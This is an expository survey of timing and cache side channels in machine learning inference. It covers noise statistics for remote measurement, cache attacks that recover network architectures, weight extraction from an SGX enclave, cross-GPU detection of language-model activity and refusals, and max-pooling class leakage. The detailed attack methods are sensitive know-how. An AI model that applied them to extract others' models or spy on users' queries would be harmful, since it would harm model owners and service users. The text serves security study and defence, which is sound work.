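# Timing leakage from machine learning inference: how hardware shapes it and what network traffic does to remote measurement

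## How response time reveals computation, and what a network adds

A timing side channel leaks information through how long a computation takes rather than through its output. The idea comes from cryptography, where a sound cipher can still reveal its key if its implementation takes slightly longer on some inputs than on others. Machine learning models can leak information in the same way. A user sends a model an input, such as a picture or a sentence, and the model computes a label, a score or some text in a step called inference. The response time can depend on the input, the training data or the model's design. The model's owner and other users of the service may want to keep any of these private.

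Whether an outsider can use the leak depends on the timing gap and the random variation in the measurements. The timing gap is the difference in mean time between the two cases the outsider wants to tell apart, such as a photograph that was in the training data and one that was not. Researchers usually give small gaps in cycles, the ticks of a processor's clock. At 2 GHz, a cycle lasts half a nanosecond, so 20,000 cycles take ten microseconds.

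### Why inference time varies

Many modern machine learning systems do more work on some inputs than on others, so their run time varies with the input. A multi-exit network stops early when an intermediate layer gives a confident enough prediction. A language model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people saw little advantage in timing neural network inference because they assumed it was a series of floating-point operations that takes about as long for every input. That assumption is roughly right for a plain image classifier.

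The model's design affects the amount of work too. In a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image models, the number of multiplications is the product of the output's width and height, the filter's width and height, and the numbers of input and output channels. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 64 channels with 3 × 3 filters therefore needs about 1.8 million multiplications, and doubling the number of filters doubles that. Each layer needs the previous one's output, so the layers run one after another and their times add up. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) used this to infer the number of layers in image classifiers from their total run time.

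The same computation can also take different amounts of time. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and an instruction that finds its data there (a hit) finishes sooner than the same instruction when it has to go to main memory (a miss). Some arithmetic units slow down on particular values, such as numbers very close to zero. Chips also save energy by switching off idle parts (power gating), and the next instruction that needs such a part has to wait for it to power back on. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single matrix instruction on a recent Intel server processor took about 50 cycles when the matrix unit had just been in use and about 20,000 when it had been idle long enough.

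The distinction matters for defence. A programmer can add dummy operations to the shorter of two paths through a program until both do equal work, but their running times may still differ because the hardware is in a different state when each one runs.

### Three observers

How well an observer can measure these differences depends on where they measure from. A co-resident observer runs a program on the same machine as the model, perhaps as another customer of the same cloud provider. That program can read the processor's cycle counter, and no network lies between it and the model. Instead of timing the model, it can time its own operations and infer from their speed what the model has just done to a cache or arithmetic unit that both programs use. But the observer has to get a program onto that machine, and for some leaks onto the same processor core.

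A querying observer has the same access as any customer. They send requests to the model over a network and time the answers. Each request yields one number, the total time taken by the server and the network. But the observer can choose the inputs and send the same one a thousand times.

An on-path observer sits between another user and the service, on the same wireless network or at an internet provider, and records the times and sizes of that user's encrypted packets without sending anything. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its timing. The observer cannot choose the input or ask for a repeat, so the number of measurements depends on the user's traffic. A service that sends its answer in many small packets gives the observer more measurements.

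Kalyanapu and colleagues distinguish the same three positions. They think an observer on the same machine could exploit all the leaks they list in common machine learning software, and a remote observer could exploit some of them.

### From processing time to response time

Duddu and colleagues ran all their tests on a local machine. They proposed that the method would extend to a model on a cloud server, and for that case they gave a formula for what a querying observer sees:

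t_res = a × t_proc + t_net + jitter

The left side is the response time, measured from when the observer sends a request to when the answer arrives. The term t_proc is the server's processing time, the part that contains information about the secret. It corresponds to service time in queueing theory, which is the time the request would need if it were the only one on the server. The term t_net is the time messages spend travelling, and jitter is the random variation in that time from one message to the next.

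Crosby, Riedi and Wallach introduced the formula in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (2007), where the factor a corrects for clock skew. The server's clock and the observer's clock run at slightly different rates, so a pause of 100 microseconds on one may measure 101 on the other. In their experiments, a was within about 1% of 1. They also explicitly assume that every request for the same task has the same processing time, that the travel time is constant, and that the jitter on each request is independent of the others and has the same distribution for every task.

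An observer who compares two kinds of request to the same server can subtract one response time from the other. This cancels t_net and leaves a times the difference in processing time, plus the difference of two jitter terms. A 1% error in a then produces an error of only a tenth of a microsecond in a gap of ten microseconds, which hardly matters. Duddu and colleagues consider an observer who instead compares a processing time with a table of times for neural networks of known depth, measured beforehand on the same type of processor. This observer can't cancel t_net by subtraction, so they have to estimate the travel time and remove it. For a model that takes half a second, a 1% clock error also adds up to five milliseconds.

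In the original model, Crosby and colleagues include every source of randomness in the jitter term, even load on the server. But the time a request spends waiting behind other requests on the server follows different rules from network delay. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026), which timed websites rather than models, stresses that service time and response time are roughly equal on an idle server and differ more as the server gets busier.

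### Recovering a key from a web server

In a classic demonstration that predates all of this work on models, Brumley and Boneh (2003) recovered a web server's private key by timing its replies over a network (*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*). Until then, people generally believed that such attacks suited smartcards and other weak devices, and that the many processes running at once on an ordinary server would mask the timing differences.

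The server used RSA, an encryption scheme with a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds q can compute the private key. To decrypt a number g, the server's software (the OpenSSL library) did part of its arithmetic modulo q. After a multiplication, it sometimes had to subtract q once more to bring the result back into range. The probability of this extra subtraction is (g mod q) / 2R, where R is a fixed power of two, so it rises as g approaches q from below and drops abruptly once g passes q. By comparing the response times for two values of g, an observer who sends queries can judge whether q lies between them, and can close in on q one binary digit at a time. The library also switched between a fast and a slow multiplication routine, which produced a timing difference in the opposite direction. The dominant effect changed during the search.

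Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring values for each guess, seven times each, and took the median of the repeats. At two guesses per digit, they needed 5,600 queries for one digit of q and 1,433,600 for the 256 digits required before a known algorithm could compute the rest. A typical run took about two hours. The attack worked between two buildings half a mile apart on a campus network, through three routers.

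Their paper also gave early evidence that the position of code in memory can change the timing gap. In a local test, they added six instructions that do nothing except shift the later code in memory. For one digit of q, the measured gap went from minus 5.4 million cycles to plus 1.3 million, although the difference in the number of instructions executed hardly changed. Profiling found no single cause, but the most prominent factors were cache behaviour and instructions that the processor had started on a wrong guess. A developer who tests a program and finds no usable gap could therefore create one with the next seemingly harmless patch.

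They preferred a defence called blinding, in which the server multiplies the incoming number by a random factor before decrypting it and divides the factor out afterwards. The decryption time then no longer depends on anything the observer chose. Blinding reduces speed by 2% to 10%. Their second choice was constant-time execution, which makes decryption take the same time whatever the input. Such code is harder to write and maintain, and a compiler may delete a dummy step because its result is never used.

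### How many measurements an observer needs

A simple calculation shows how noise makes two cases harder to tell apart. Suppose an observer knows the mean response time for each case, and the means differ by Δ. Each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The observer averages n measurements of an unknown case and picks the case whose mean is closer to that average, so the decision threshold is halfway between the two means.

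Averaging shrinks the spread of the noise from σ to σ/√n. The observer errs when the averaged noise carries the result past the threshold, a distance of Δ/2. Measured in units of the smaller spread, that distance is (Δ/2) ÷ (σ/√n), or Δ√n / 2σ. So

error = Φ(−Δ√n / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(−2.326) is 0.01, an error rate of 1% requires Δ√n / 2σ to equal 2.326, and solving for n gives

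n ≈ (4.65 σ / Δ)²

The square does the damage. A gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many measurements.

A realistic σ is the roughly 30,000 cycles, or about 15 microseconds at 2 GHz, that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured over a single-hop connection. Their paper also gives three timing gaps to compare with this σ.

| Timing gap | Where such a gap arises | Length at 2 GHz | Measurements for 1% error |
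|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 cycles | matrix unit waking from its deepest idle state | 10 µs | 49 |
| 200 cycles | cache miss instead of a hit | 0.1 µs | 487,000 |
| 150 cycles | vector unit (AVX-512) waking up | 0.075 µs | 866,000 |

At a hundred requests a second, the largest of these gaps, 20,000 cycles, takes half a second to detect, and the smallest, 150 cycles, takes about two hours and twenty-four minutes. A single measurement gives the wrong answer 37% of the time with the largest gap and nearly half the time with the smallest.

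These counts are for one yes-or-no decision by an observer who already knows both means. If the observer must instead decide whether two sets of measurements differ, both sets contribute noise, and each must be twice as large. Secrets with many parts require still more measurements. An observer who reads 256 bits with a 1% chance of error on each gets all of them right only about 8% of the time. Cutting the error per bit to 0.01% takes about two and a half times as many measurements.

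Halving σ cuts the number of measurements needed by three quarters. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues likewise say in *Timeless Timing Attacks* that jitter largely determines the number of measurements, and that the network path is a significant source of jitter.

### When the noise is not normal

Real network delays break the assumptions behind the formula in several ways, and not all of them favour the defender.

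The network path sets a minimum delay but no maximum. Crosby and colleagues ran tens of millions of trials in which a server paused for a known time, between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds, before replying to machines on the campus network or across the Internet. The response times were far from normally distributed. In the example they plot, from an Internet host, the distribution has two peaks and a long tail to the right. Such a tail distorts the mean. If one message in a thousand is delayed by an extra ten milliseconds, the mean rises by ten microseconds, as much as the entire 20,000-cycle gap in the table. Morgan (2015), in *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical*, also criticizes the mean and recommends robust statistics, which a few extreme values barely move.

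The median is the obvious way to summarize repeated measurements, and Brumley and Boneh used it. If the noise were normal, the median would need only about 57% more measurements than the mean for the same accuracy. The minimum is also appealing because a network can add delay but never remove it, so the fastest reply should contain the least noise. Bozzolan and colleagues use the minimum to remove travel time. They send a second request that requires almost no computation from the server and subtract its shortest observed round trip from every measurement.

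Crosby and colleagues knew the true length of the pause before every reply, so they could check how well the median and the minimum worked as estimates. Neither did well. Over the Internet, everything above roughly the tenth percentile was very noisy, including the median, and the minimum gave several times the error of the best choice. The low percentiles just above the minimum were the steadiest, so the researchers based a test on them. It takes the interval between two low percentiles in each set of measurements and treats the sets as different if the intervals do not overlap. With 1,000 measurements, the test could separate processing times 200 nanoseconds apart on the local network and, from the best-placed machines, 30 microseconds apart across the Internet.

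With 2,000 measurements on the local network, the test could resolve 100 nanoseconds, or 200 cycles at 2 GHz, with error rates under 5%. By the formula above, with σ at 30,000 cycles and the same 5% error, this would take about 244,000 measurements. Part of the difference comes from test conditions, since Crosby and colleagues used a quiet network and an otherwise idle server. They also let the test choose its percentiles using the right answers, to model the best possible attacker. Another part comes from the statistic, because when a large share of replies falls into a narrow band, an observer who looks only at that band faces far less noise than the overall spread suggests. For one local machine, 39% of replies arrived within two microseconds of each other. A finding that a small timing gap can't be measured remotely therefore applies to a particular network and a particular way of combining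 the measurements.

Distance was a poor guide to noise. In one of the Internet data sets, the machine with the least residual noise was 24 hops away on another continent, and a machine two hops away was twice as noisy. The equipment at the two ends could matter more than distance. On a short local link, a fast Intel network card left about 1.4 microseconds of residual noise, compared with 0.05 for a plain built-in one. When a Pentium 4 laptop timed short pauses, about a third of the measurements gave the same value regardless of the pause's length, possibly because the processor was entering a sleep state to save power.

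Drift is a bigger problem for the observer than skew. Routes change, and traffic rises and falls over the day, so an observer who times one kind of request in the morning and the other in the afternoon may find a difference of several microseconds that has nothing to do with the secret. No amount of averaging removes it. The usual remedy is to mix the two kinds of request and compare neighbouring ones, so that a slow change affects both alike. Morgan suggests working with pairwise differences for a similar reason, and Crosby and colleagues sent their trials in random order.

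Measurements close together in time also tend to resemble each other, because the same burst of traffic delays them all. Averaging n measurements reduces independent noise to σ/√n, but it reduces correlated noise less. If each measurement's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically for measurements further apart, the observer needs about three times as many measurements as the formula gives, or about 150 instead of 49 and 2.6 million instead of 866,000. Spacing the requests out weakens the correlation, but collecting the measurements then takes longer, which leaves more time for drift.

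For any real model, we still need to know how the hardware shapes the timing gap and how much of that gap an observer can measure remotely. The size of the gap, Δ, depends on the program and on the processor or graphics chip that runs it. The size of the noise, σ, and its form depend on the path to the observer and on the server's load from other users. Few studies of machine learning models have varied both the hardware and these sources of noise. Biton and colleagues timed an object detector on the machine itself and through a VPN, but left other hardware components and the influence of network traffic to future work.

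## Shared processor caches and memory

An observer on the same machine can often tell a cache hit from a miss with one measurement, while doing so over a single-hop network connection can take nearly half a million. The observer times its own memory accesses to learn which parts of the cache the model has just used. For many models, this is enough to work out the layer sizes.

### How one program senses another's memory use

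A cache stores copies of memory in lines, usually of 64 bytes. Each processor core has its own small caches, and all the cores on a chip typically share a larger last-level cache. A program can't read another program's data there, but the two compete for space, and each can time its own reads.

Most cache-timing research on neural networks uses one of two techniques. Flush+Reload requires memory that the observer's program shares with the model's, such as the code of a mathematical library that the operating system keeps in memory only once. The observer flushes one cache line of that code, waits, and times how long it takes to read it. The read is fast if the model has run that code in the meantime, which brings the line back into the cache, and slow if it hasn't.

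Prime+Probe works without shared memory. Each memory address can be cached in only one small group of cache lines, called a set. The observer fills a set with their own data, waits, and reads the data back. If the model has used an address that belongs to the same set, its data has pushed out some of the observer's, and the read takes longer. The observer learns which set the model used, but not which address. Prime+Probe is also noisier than Flush+Reload, partly because the processor's rule for choosing which line to discard is hard to predict. But it works in more places, because Flush+Reload often depends on the merging of identical memory pages, which most cloud providers have switched off (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020, *Cache Telepathy*).

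A single cache hit or miss reveals little, so the observer repeats the measurement every few thousand cycles to record when the model ran a particular function, how often and for how long.

### Layer sizes from repeated loops

Yan and colleagues used such records to work out the architecture of image classifiers, meaning the number, type and size of their layers. Their method works because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. A fully connected layer is one multiplication. For a convolutional layer, the software usually writes each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the image as a column of another. The first matrix then has one row per filter, and the length of each row is the number of input channels times the square of the filter's width. The dimensions of the matrices therefore reveal most of the architecture.

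The matrices are too big for the cache, so mathematical libraries cut them into blocks and process them in nested loops. On the test machine, the open-source library OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 by 256 numbers for the first matrix and 256 by 16,384 for the second. The number of iterations in each loop is the matrix dimension divided by the block size, rounded up. Since the block sizes are public, an observer who counts the iterations can work out each dimension to within one block.

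The length of the last two rounds narrows the estimate of the matrix's size further, because OpenBLAS divides the remaining rows equally between them. A matrix with 1,900 rows takes four rounds, two of 512 rows and two of 438. If the observer measures the last round as taking 86% as long as a full one, and time is proportional to block size, the matrix has about 2 × 512 + 2 × 0.86 × 512 rows, or 1,905.

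This calculation fails when a dimension is no more than twice the block size, because no full round is left for comparison. The observer then learns only a range, but the constraints of network design often exclude all but one value in it. For one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, the measurements narrowed the row length to between 68 and 384, and the previous layer appeared to have about 118 channels. The row length must be the number of channels times a square number. Since 118 × 4 is 472, only 118 × 1 falls within the range, so the filters must be one pixel wide.

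The model and the observer's program ran as separate processes on different cores of a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8 MB shared cache. Both ran under the same operating system, with no virtual machines between them, and the model used a single thread. The targets were ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. Intel's MKL library is closed-source, so the researchers had to reverse engineer its block sizes. The table gives the number of architectures that remained possible.

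| Library and technique | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measurement | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last figure for ResNet-50 is so large because MKL handles small matrices with a single loop, which Prime+Probe could not follow.

The numbers in the first row depend heavily on what counts as a possible architecture. For VGG-16, the researchers allowed 32 filter counts and 11 filter sizes in each of five distinct layers, which gives 352⁵ combinations. In a 2018 preprint, Yan and colleagues had started from more than 10³⁵ for VGG and also ended with 16 candidates. The number of remaining candidates is more informative, because someone copying the model has to train every one. Assuming two days on a rented GPU for each, Yan and colleagues estimated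 that training would cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144. The cache measurements provide no information about the weights, the numbers that the original model learned in training.

A library could avoid the leak by not using blocks, but multiplication would be very slow. Smaller matrices would hide some layers, mainly the last few. The more general remedy is to divide the last-level cache between customers, which recent Intel processors support. The researchers discussed these defences but did not test them.

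### Models compiled into standalone programs

The method needs a known library whose functions the observer can watch. Deep learning compilers such as TVM and Glow eliminate that library by turning a model into a standalone program, with code generated for each operation, such as a convolution or pooling step. Flush+Reload then has no shared code to monitor, and the observer can't study the code in advance because it differs from model to model.

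*DeepCache* (2024), by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, showed that these programs also leak through the loops the compiler generates. The compiler chooses block sizes and a loop order for each operation to make good use of the cache. In one example, a convolution with 128 input and 256 output channels becomes a set of loops over blocks of 8 and 32 channels. A different convolution gets different loops, which leave a different pattern in the cache.

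The patterns are too noisy to read by eye, so the researchers trained two neural networks to analyse them. One turns a series of Prime+Probe measurements into a short fingerprint that stays roughly the same each time the operation runs. The other finds where the pattern starts over, which gives the number of repetitions. The researchers then looked up the closest match in a database of operations from public image models. The full collection held 372 operations from 30 models, but they kept the two targets, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data.

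On an Intel Core i7-9700K, an observer who measured the last-level cache could identify every operation and all its settings in VGG16 and ResNet18 when Glow had compiled them. When TVM had compiled them, the observer could identify every operation and setting in VGG16, and 95.2% of operation types and 92.6% of settings in ResNet18. The observer had to share the chip with the model, though not a core, and had to know which compiler the model's owner had used. The method looks up operations in a database and can only identify those already in it, so the results apply to models built from common parts.

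Measurements of a core's private cache gave worse results, with only about 72% of settings correct for ResNet18 compiled with Glow, although they should have been cleaner. The researchers traced most of the errors to inefficient code. In one convolution, Glow's inner loop reads two new cache lines in each of 512 rounds, for a total of 64 KB, twice what the private cache holds. The loop overwrites the whole cache between measurements, so every set looks used and the pattern disappears. The 12 MB last-level cache is large enough to preserve the pattern. TVM's better-optimized code left clearer patterns in the private cache, so improving Glow could make its programs leak more there.

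### Weights from inside an enclave

Weights are harder to recover than layer sizes, because the model usually does the same operations whatever their values. Activation functions can be an exception. A network applies these non-linear functions to each neuron's output, and many of them use the exponential function. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used activation functions to extract weights from a network inside an Intel SGX enclave. An enclave is a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read, and companies market enclaves as a safe place for confidential models on other people's servers.

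The observer here is that administrator, who has far more control than another customer of the same cloud. A research tool called SGX-Step lets the observer interrupt the enclave after every instruction and note which 4 KB page of memory it has just used. This gives an exact count of the instructions that ran on each page. Because the observer counts instructions and doesn't measure time, this is not strictly a timing side channel. But it exploits the same weakness that causes many timing leaks, which is code that does more work for some values than for others.

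The exponential function in Intel's library for enclaves can return at 11 different points, depending on its input. For any input above 88.72168, the result is too large to represent, and the function returns after 17 instructions. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a secret weight and then applies the exponential. The observer can find the weight by varying the input until they locate the value above which the function returns early. If that value is 3.2164, the weight is 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58.

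A neuron in a real network adds up several weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. Each threshold gives one equation with several unknowns, so the observer repeats the search with different combinations of inputs until there are as many equations as unknowns. The main test network estimated insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, for a total of 1,200 parameters.

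Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 parameters. Each step of the search uses one query to halve the remaining interval. After 20 steps per parameter, or 24,000 queries in total, the average error was 0.008, which the researchers describe as under 1%. The worst parameter was still off by 4.5, and five more steps reduced that error to about 0.26. The search reached the limit of the number format after 55 steps. Earlier methods that use only a model's outputs need around 100 queries per parameter, as well as the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

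The network was a convenient target because it ran on TensorFlow Microlite, a version of TensorFlow for very small devices, and its first layer used the bare exponential as its activation function. The method also recovered the first layer of a second test network, which had only four neurons in that layer and used the more common sigmoid function. Deeper layers were much harder to recover. A sigmoid outputs only values between 0 and 1, so it is hard for the observer to push the next layer up to a threshold near 88. In the second layer, the researchers found many threshold points but could not determine the signs needed to solve for the weights.

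The same study checked other machine learning software for memory accesses that depend on the input. It found none in the functions it checked in the standard processor version of TensorFlow, but PyTorch had them in its sigmoid function. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the result in TensorFlow Microlite depended on compiler optimization. With optimization on, the compiler produced code without a branch. With it off, the negative and non-negative cases differed by one instruction. Where the software was safe, it was because branch-free code is fast, not because it was designed to be secure. Cryptographic libraries avoid such branches on purpose, and the researchers recommend that machine learning libraries do the same. A service could also limit the size of inputs, which would rule out the fast search but leave the branch in place.

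### A language model sensed from another GPU

Cloud providers often rent out the GPUs in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory and caches, so none of the techniques above would work between them. But the GPUs still exchange data with the server's main memory, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak there. The observer's program on one GPU repeatedly times reads from its own buffer in main memory. The reads take longer when another GPU is writing through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles all requests to a bank of memory chips.

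The slowdown depends less on the amount of data than on how widely it is spread. When a GPU wrote 4 GB per second to a large region, the observer's reads took 80 nanoseconds longer. Writing at the same rate to a small region did not slow them. The likely reason is address translation. Before a GPU's data reaches main memory, a unit called the IOMMU looks up where each page is. It caches recent lookups, but when the data covers many pages it must also read tables in main memory, which adds traffic. On the only one of their three machines where the researchers could switch translation off, the effect disappeared when they did so and returned when they switched it on again.

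The probe can detect a language model only if the model keeps sending data to main memory, and a model that fits entirely on its GPU has little need to do so. When the GPU is too small, the operator can keep some of the weights in main memory, which is called CPU offloading. Data then moves in both directions throughout text generation. In the test, about 8 GB per second of weights went to the GPU, and about 1 GB per second of intermediate results came back to main memory. Controlled tests showed that only writes to main memory strongly affected the probe, so the intermediate results must have caused the leak.

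On a workstation with two Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, Song and colleagues tried to detect when an offloaded model with 1.5 billion parameters was generating text. Using the median read time in each half-second, they reached an AUC of 0.888 over 20 requests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active half-second has a higher median read time than a randomly chosen idle one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold set on the first ten requests, they detected nine of the next ten.

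The researchers had to detect a difference of about 6 nanoseconds on reads that took 872. Over a minute, the baseline itself can drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds, at least forty times as much. With a fixed threshold, a slow rise in the baseline would look like activity, and a fall would hide it. The researchers therefore compared each reading with the probe's own recent history. Measuring active and idle periods back to back cancels drift almost completely, as it does for network delay, but it requires knowing when the model is active, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Drift interferes most with detecting slow models. A heavily offloaded model with 7 billion parameters took more than a second per token (a word or part of one), and its AUC was 0.53.

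The signal was stronger on a second server, which had two processors and newer GPUs. There the researchers also estimated the length of each answer from how long the disturbance lasted. When answer length was left to the model, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 means the estimates put the answers in exactly the right order. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, it was 0.95 to 0.998 across five models. The fixed-length figures include only runs in which the detector separated the requests cleanly, which it did in six of nine runs with the three larger models. In the other three runs, drift made it miss requests, or it split single answers into many pieces.

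Response length can also reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are short. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method distinguished refusals from other answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and 0.82 in two of three runs (chance is 0.5) and failed in the third. It did not work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused.

This leak can be used only if requests come one at a time, a couple of seconds apart, and main memory is busy. On an otherwise idle server, the observer has to create the memory load themselves, which the operator could notice. For sorting answers into short, medium and long, the timing model was mostly no better than a crude measure of how busy the other GPU was.

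The researchers also tested a common production setup, the serving software vLLM with LMCache, which moves a model's stored results for earlier text to main memory (a prompt cache, not a processor cache). The AUC stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, about chance, even under heavy load. LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic between them. In separate tests with artificial traffic, the leak disappeared when traffic averaged less than about 2 GB per second. That would explain why the LMCache setup showed no leak, although the models that leaked ran on different machines. The leak therefore seems to threaten mainly operators who save money by keeping weights in main memory.

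Customers on separate memory controllers are almost entirely safe from each other. On the two-processor server, where each processor has its own memory controller, activity on the same controller lengthened the reads by 336 nanoseconds, while activity on the other lengthened them by 0.3 nanoseconds. A program can also protect itself by spreading its writes over the same amount of memory, 256 MiB, whatever it is doing. An observer who retrained against this defence did no better than chance, but the researchers did not measure how much the defence slows the program.

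### Cache measurements over a network

All these observers run a program on the model's own machine. Earlier researchers had measured cache effects remotely by timing a server's complete responses, but averaging out the network noise took hours or days, and the server had to run suitable code. *NetCAT* (Kurth, Gras and colleagues, 2020) showed a more direct way, through the network card. Since 2012, Intel's server processors have let network cards write incoming data straight into the last-level cache, because main memory can't keep up with fast networks. The card therefore shares the cache with the processor's cores, and someone who controls what the card reads and writes can carry out Prime+Probe from another machine.

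This requires a connection that supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read and write an agreed region of another's memory without involving its operating system. Many data centres offer it. The researchers connected two servers with Intel Xeon Silver 4110 processors through fast InfiniBand cards. A remote read took 1,550 nanoseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 110. With so little noise, they could tell whether the data came from the cache or from main memory. At that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 100 nanoseconds with a 1% error rate would take about 26 measurements.

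The observer must be on the same data centre network as the server and have RDMA access to it, and the server must have Intel's direct cache writing switched on, as it is by default. Even then, the observer sees only part of the cache. The network card could place new data in only two lines of each set, out of 20 on one processor and 11 on another. A program's own data can go into the other lines too, so a cooperating program on the server had to fill nearly every line of a set to send the observer a signal.

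The attack targeted another user's keystrokes in an SSH session, a common form of encrypted remote login. Each keystroke travels in its own packet, which leaves a trace in the cache when it arrives. Kurth and colleagues detected these packets with a true positive rate of 85% and used the intervals between them to guess the typed words. Their accuracy was on average 11.7% lower than that of an observer on the server itself. They mention machine learning as one of the applications that use RDMA but did not test the attack on it. Against a model server, the technique would reveal request arrival times more readily than layer sizes.

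An ordinary customer of a model service has no RDMA connection to it. Over a standard network connection, they could detect cache misses only if one input caused many more than another.

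## PyTorch image classifiers on two Intel processors

An observer who can't watch the cache may still be able to time the whole inference. Two groups of researchers have timed ordinary image classifiers this way, one to try to learn the number of layers and the other to try to learn what kind of object was in the picture. Both had in mind a model on a remote cloud server, but they measured the time on the same machine that ran the model.

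### Depth from total run time

Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of known depth on an Intel Xeon Gold 5115 server processor, averaging 20 runs per network. They fitted a regression model that predicts depth from time and applied it to three target networks.

Run time alone doesn't determine depth, because wider layers also take longer. In the sample data, the standard VGG classifiers took 0.60 seconds with 16 layers and 0.76 seconds with 19, but a 16-layer version with more parameters took 0.86 seconds. The best regression model, a random forest, explained 86% of the variance in depth. Its mean squared error was 3.77, so it was typically off by about two layers.

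The three target networks had 9, 11 and 13 layers, counting pooling layers. The random forest predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. Duddu and colleagues rounded every prediction up and got all three depths right. Ordinary rounding would have turned the second prediction into 10 instead of 11. The next best regression model predicted 8.1, 10.02 and 12.6, and ordinary rounding would have made the first two wrong.

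They then ran an automated search for a substitute network of the predicted depth and trained the candidates to copy the target's answers. The substitutes classified 85% to 86% of test images correctly, compared with 88% to 90% for the originals. Duddu and colleagues do not report a search run without the predicted depth, so it is hard to say how much the timing helped.

They also used a favourable clock, Python's process_time(), which counts only the processor time the program itself uses, so other programs barely affect it. It adds up the time of all the program's threads, so if a layer runs on several cores at once, it counts the work on every core, while an outside observer sees only the elapsed time.

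Duddu and colleagues also found that the same architecture took different times on different datasets. AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 0.29 seconds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.37 seconds on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). VGG took 0.44 seconds on MNIST and 0.64 seconds on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that an observer needs a separate timing profile for each dataset. But as they point out, the network does more multiplications on CIFAR-10, because its images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour, while MNIST images are 28 × 28 in greyscale. The comparison therefore shows that a profile depends on the size of the input. Testing whether the training data also matters would require datasets with images of the same size.

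### How max pooling leaks the class

In *Whispering MLaaS*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023) tested whether inference time differs between images of the same size in the same network. They found that it depends on what is in the picture, and they traced most of this effect, which they call Class-Leakage, to max pooling in PyTorch.

Max pooling shrinks the output of a convolutional layer. It slides a window, in this case 3 × 3, over the values and keeps only the largest value in each window. PyTorch's code goes through the nine values in turn, and an "if" statement stores a value and its position only when that value is larger than the largest so far.

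The number of times the code stores a value depends on the order of the values. It stores a value once if the largest comes first and nine times if the values rise steadily. For nine different values in random order, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8. The preceding ReLU function produces many zeros, and a window full of zeros needs only one store. Each store takes very little time, but a pooling layer processes thousands of windows per image.

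The network computes the predicted class only at the end, so the code has no access to it, and the number of stores depends on the class only indirectly. Pictures of ships probably activate many of the same filters in similar places, so their windows contain similar patterns of large values and zeros. The total number of stores then tends to be similar across pictures of ships and different for frogs.

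To test this explanation, the researchers built a small network with two max-pooling layers and timed each layer separately. The pooling layers took about a quarter of the total time, and their times separated the classes far better than those of any other layer. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which has no "if" statement, the separation dropped to the level of the other layers. They also counted the stores for one image of each class. In the first pooling layer, the class with more stores had the longer median time in 44 of the 45 pairs of classes.

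### When two classes count as distinguishable

Shukla and colleagues timed several images of each class many times and ran a t-test on each pair of classes. The t statistic is the difference between the two mean times divided by the standard error of that difference. With n measurements per class and the same standard deviation σ in both, it is

|t| = (Δ / σ) × √(n / 2)

where Δ is the timing gap. The researchers called a pair distinguishable if |t| was above 4.5, which they equate with a confidence of 99.999%.

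A pair can pass this test even if one measurement barely helps to tell the two classes apart. Suppose each class has 50,000 measurements, from 100 images timed 500 times each (the numbers the researchers used to train a classifier on the timings). A gap between their means of 2.8% of σ is enough to pass. With one measurement, an observer would guess the right class 50.6% of the time, and would need about 27,000 measurements to cut the error rate to 1%.

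The researchers are wrong to treat anything below half of all pairs as random guessing. If the classes did not differ and the measurements were independent, a test at 99.999% confidence would flag almost none of the 45 pairs. In a version of the small network trained for privacy, the convolutional layers still separated 18 pairs on average. Either those layers leak as well, or something else made the times differ.

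The test may be picking up differences between particular images, since five hundred timings of one image are not independent evidence about its class. Drift in the machine's speed is another possible explanation. The instructions for the researchers' published code, also titled *Whispering MLaaS* (2023), include flushing the cache before collecting the timings for each class. If the researchers timed the classes one after another, a slow change in speed would look like a difference between classes.

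One further experiment does suggest that an image's class affects how long the model takes to classify it. The researchers timed 2,000 different images of each class and ranked the ten classes by total time. Across four partly overlapping batches of images, 80% of the positions in the ranking were consistent.

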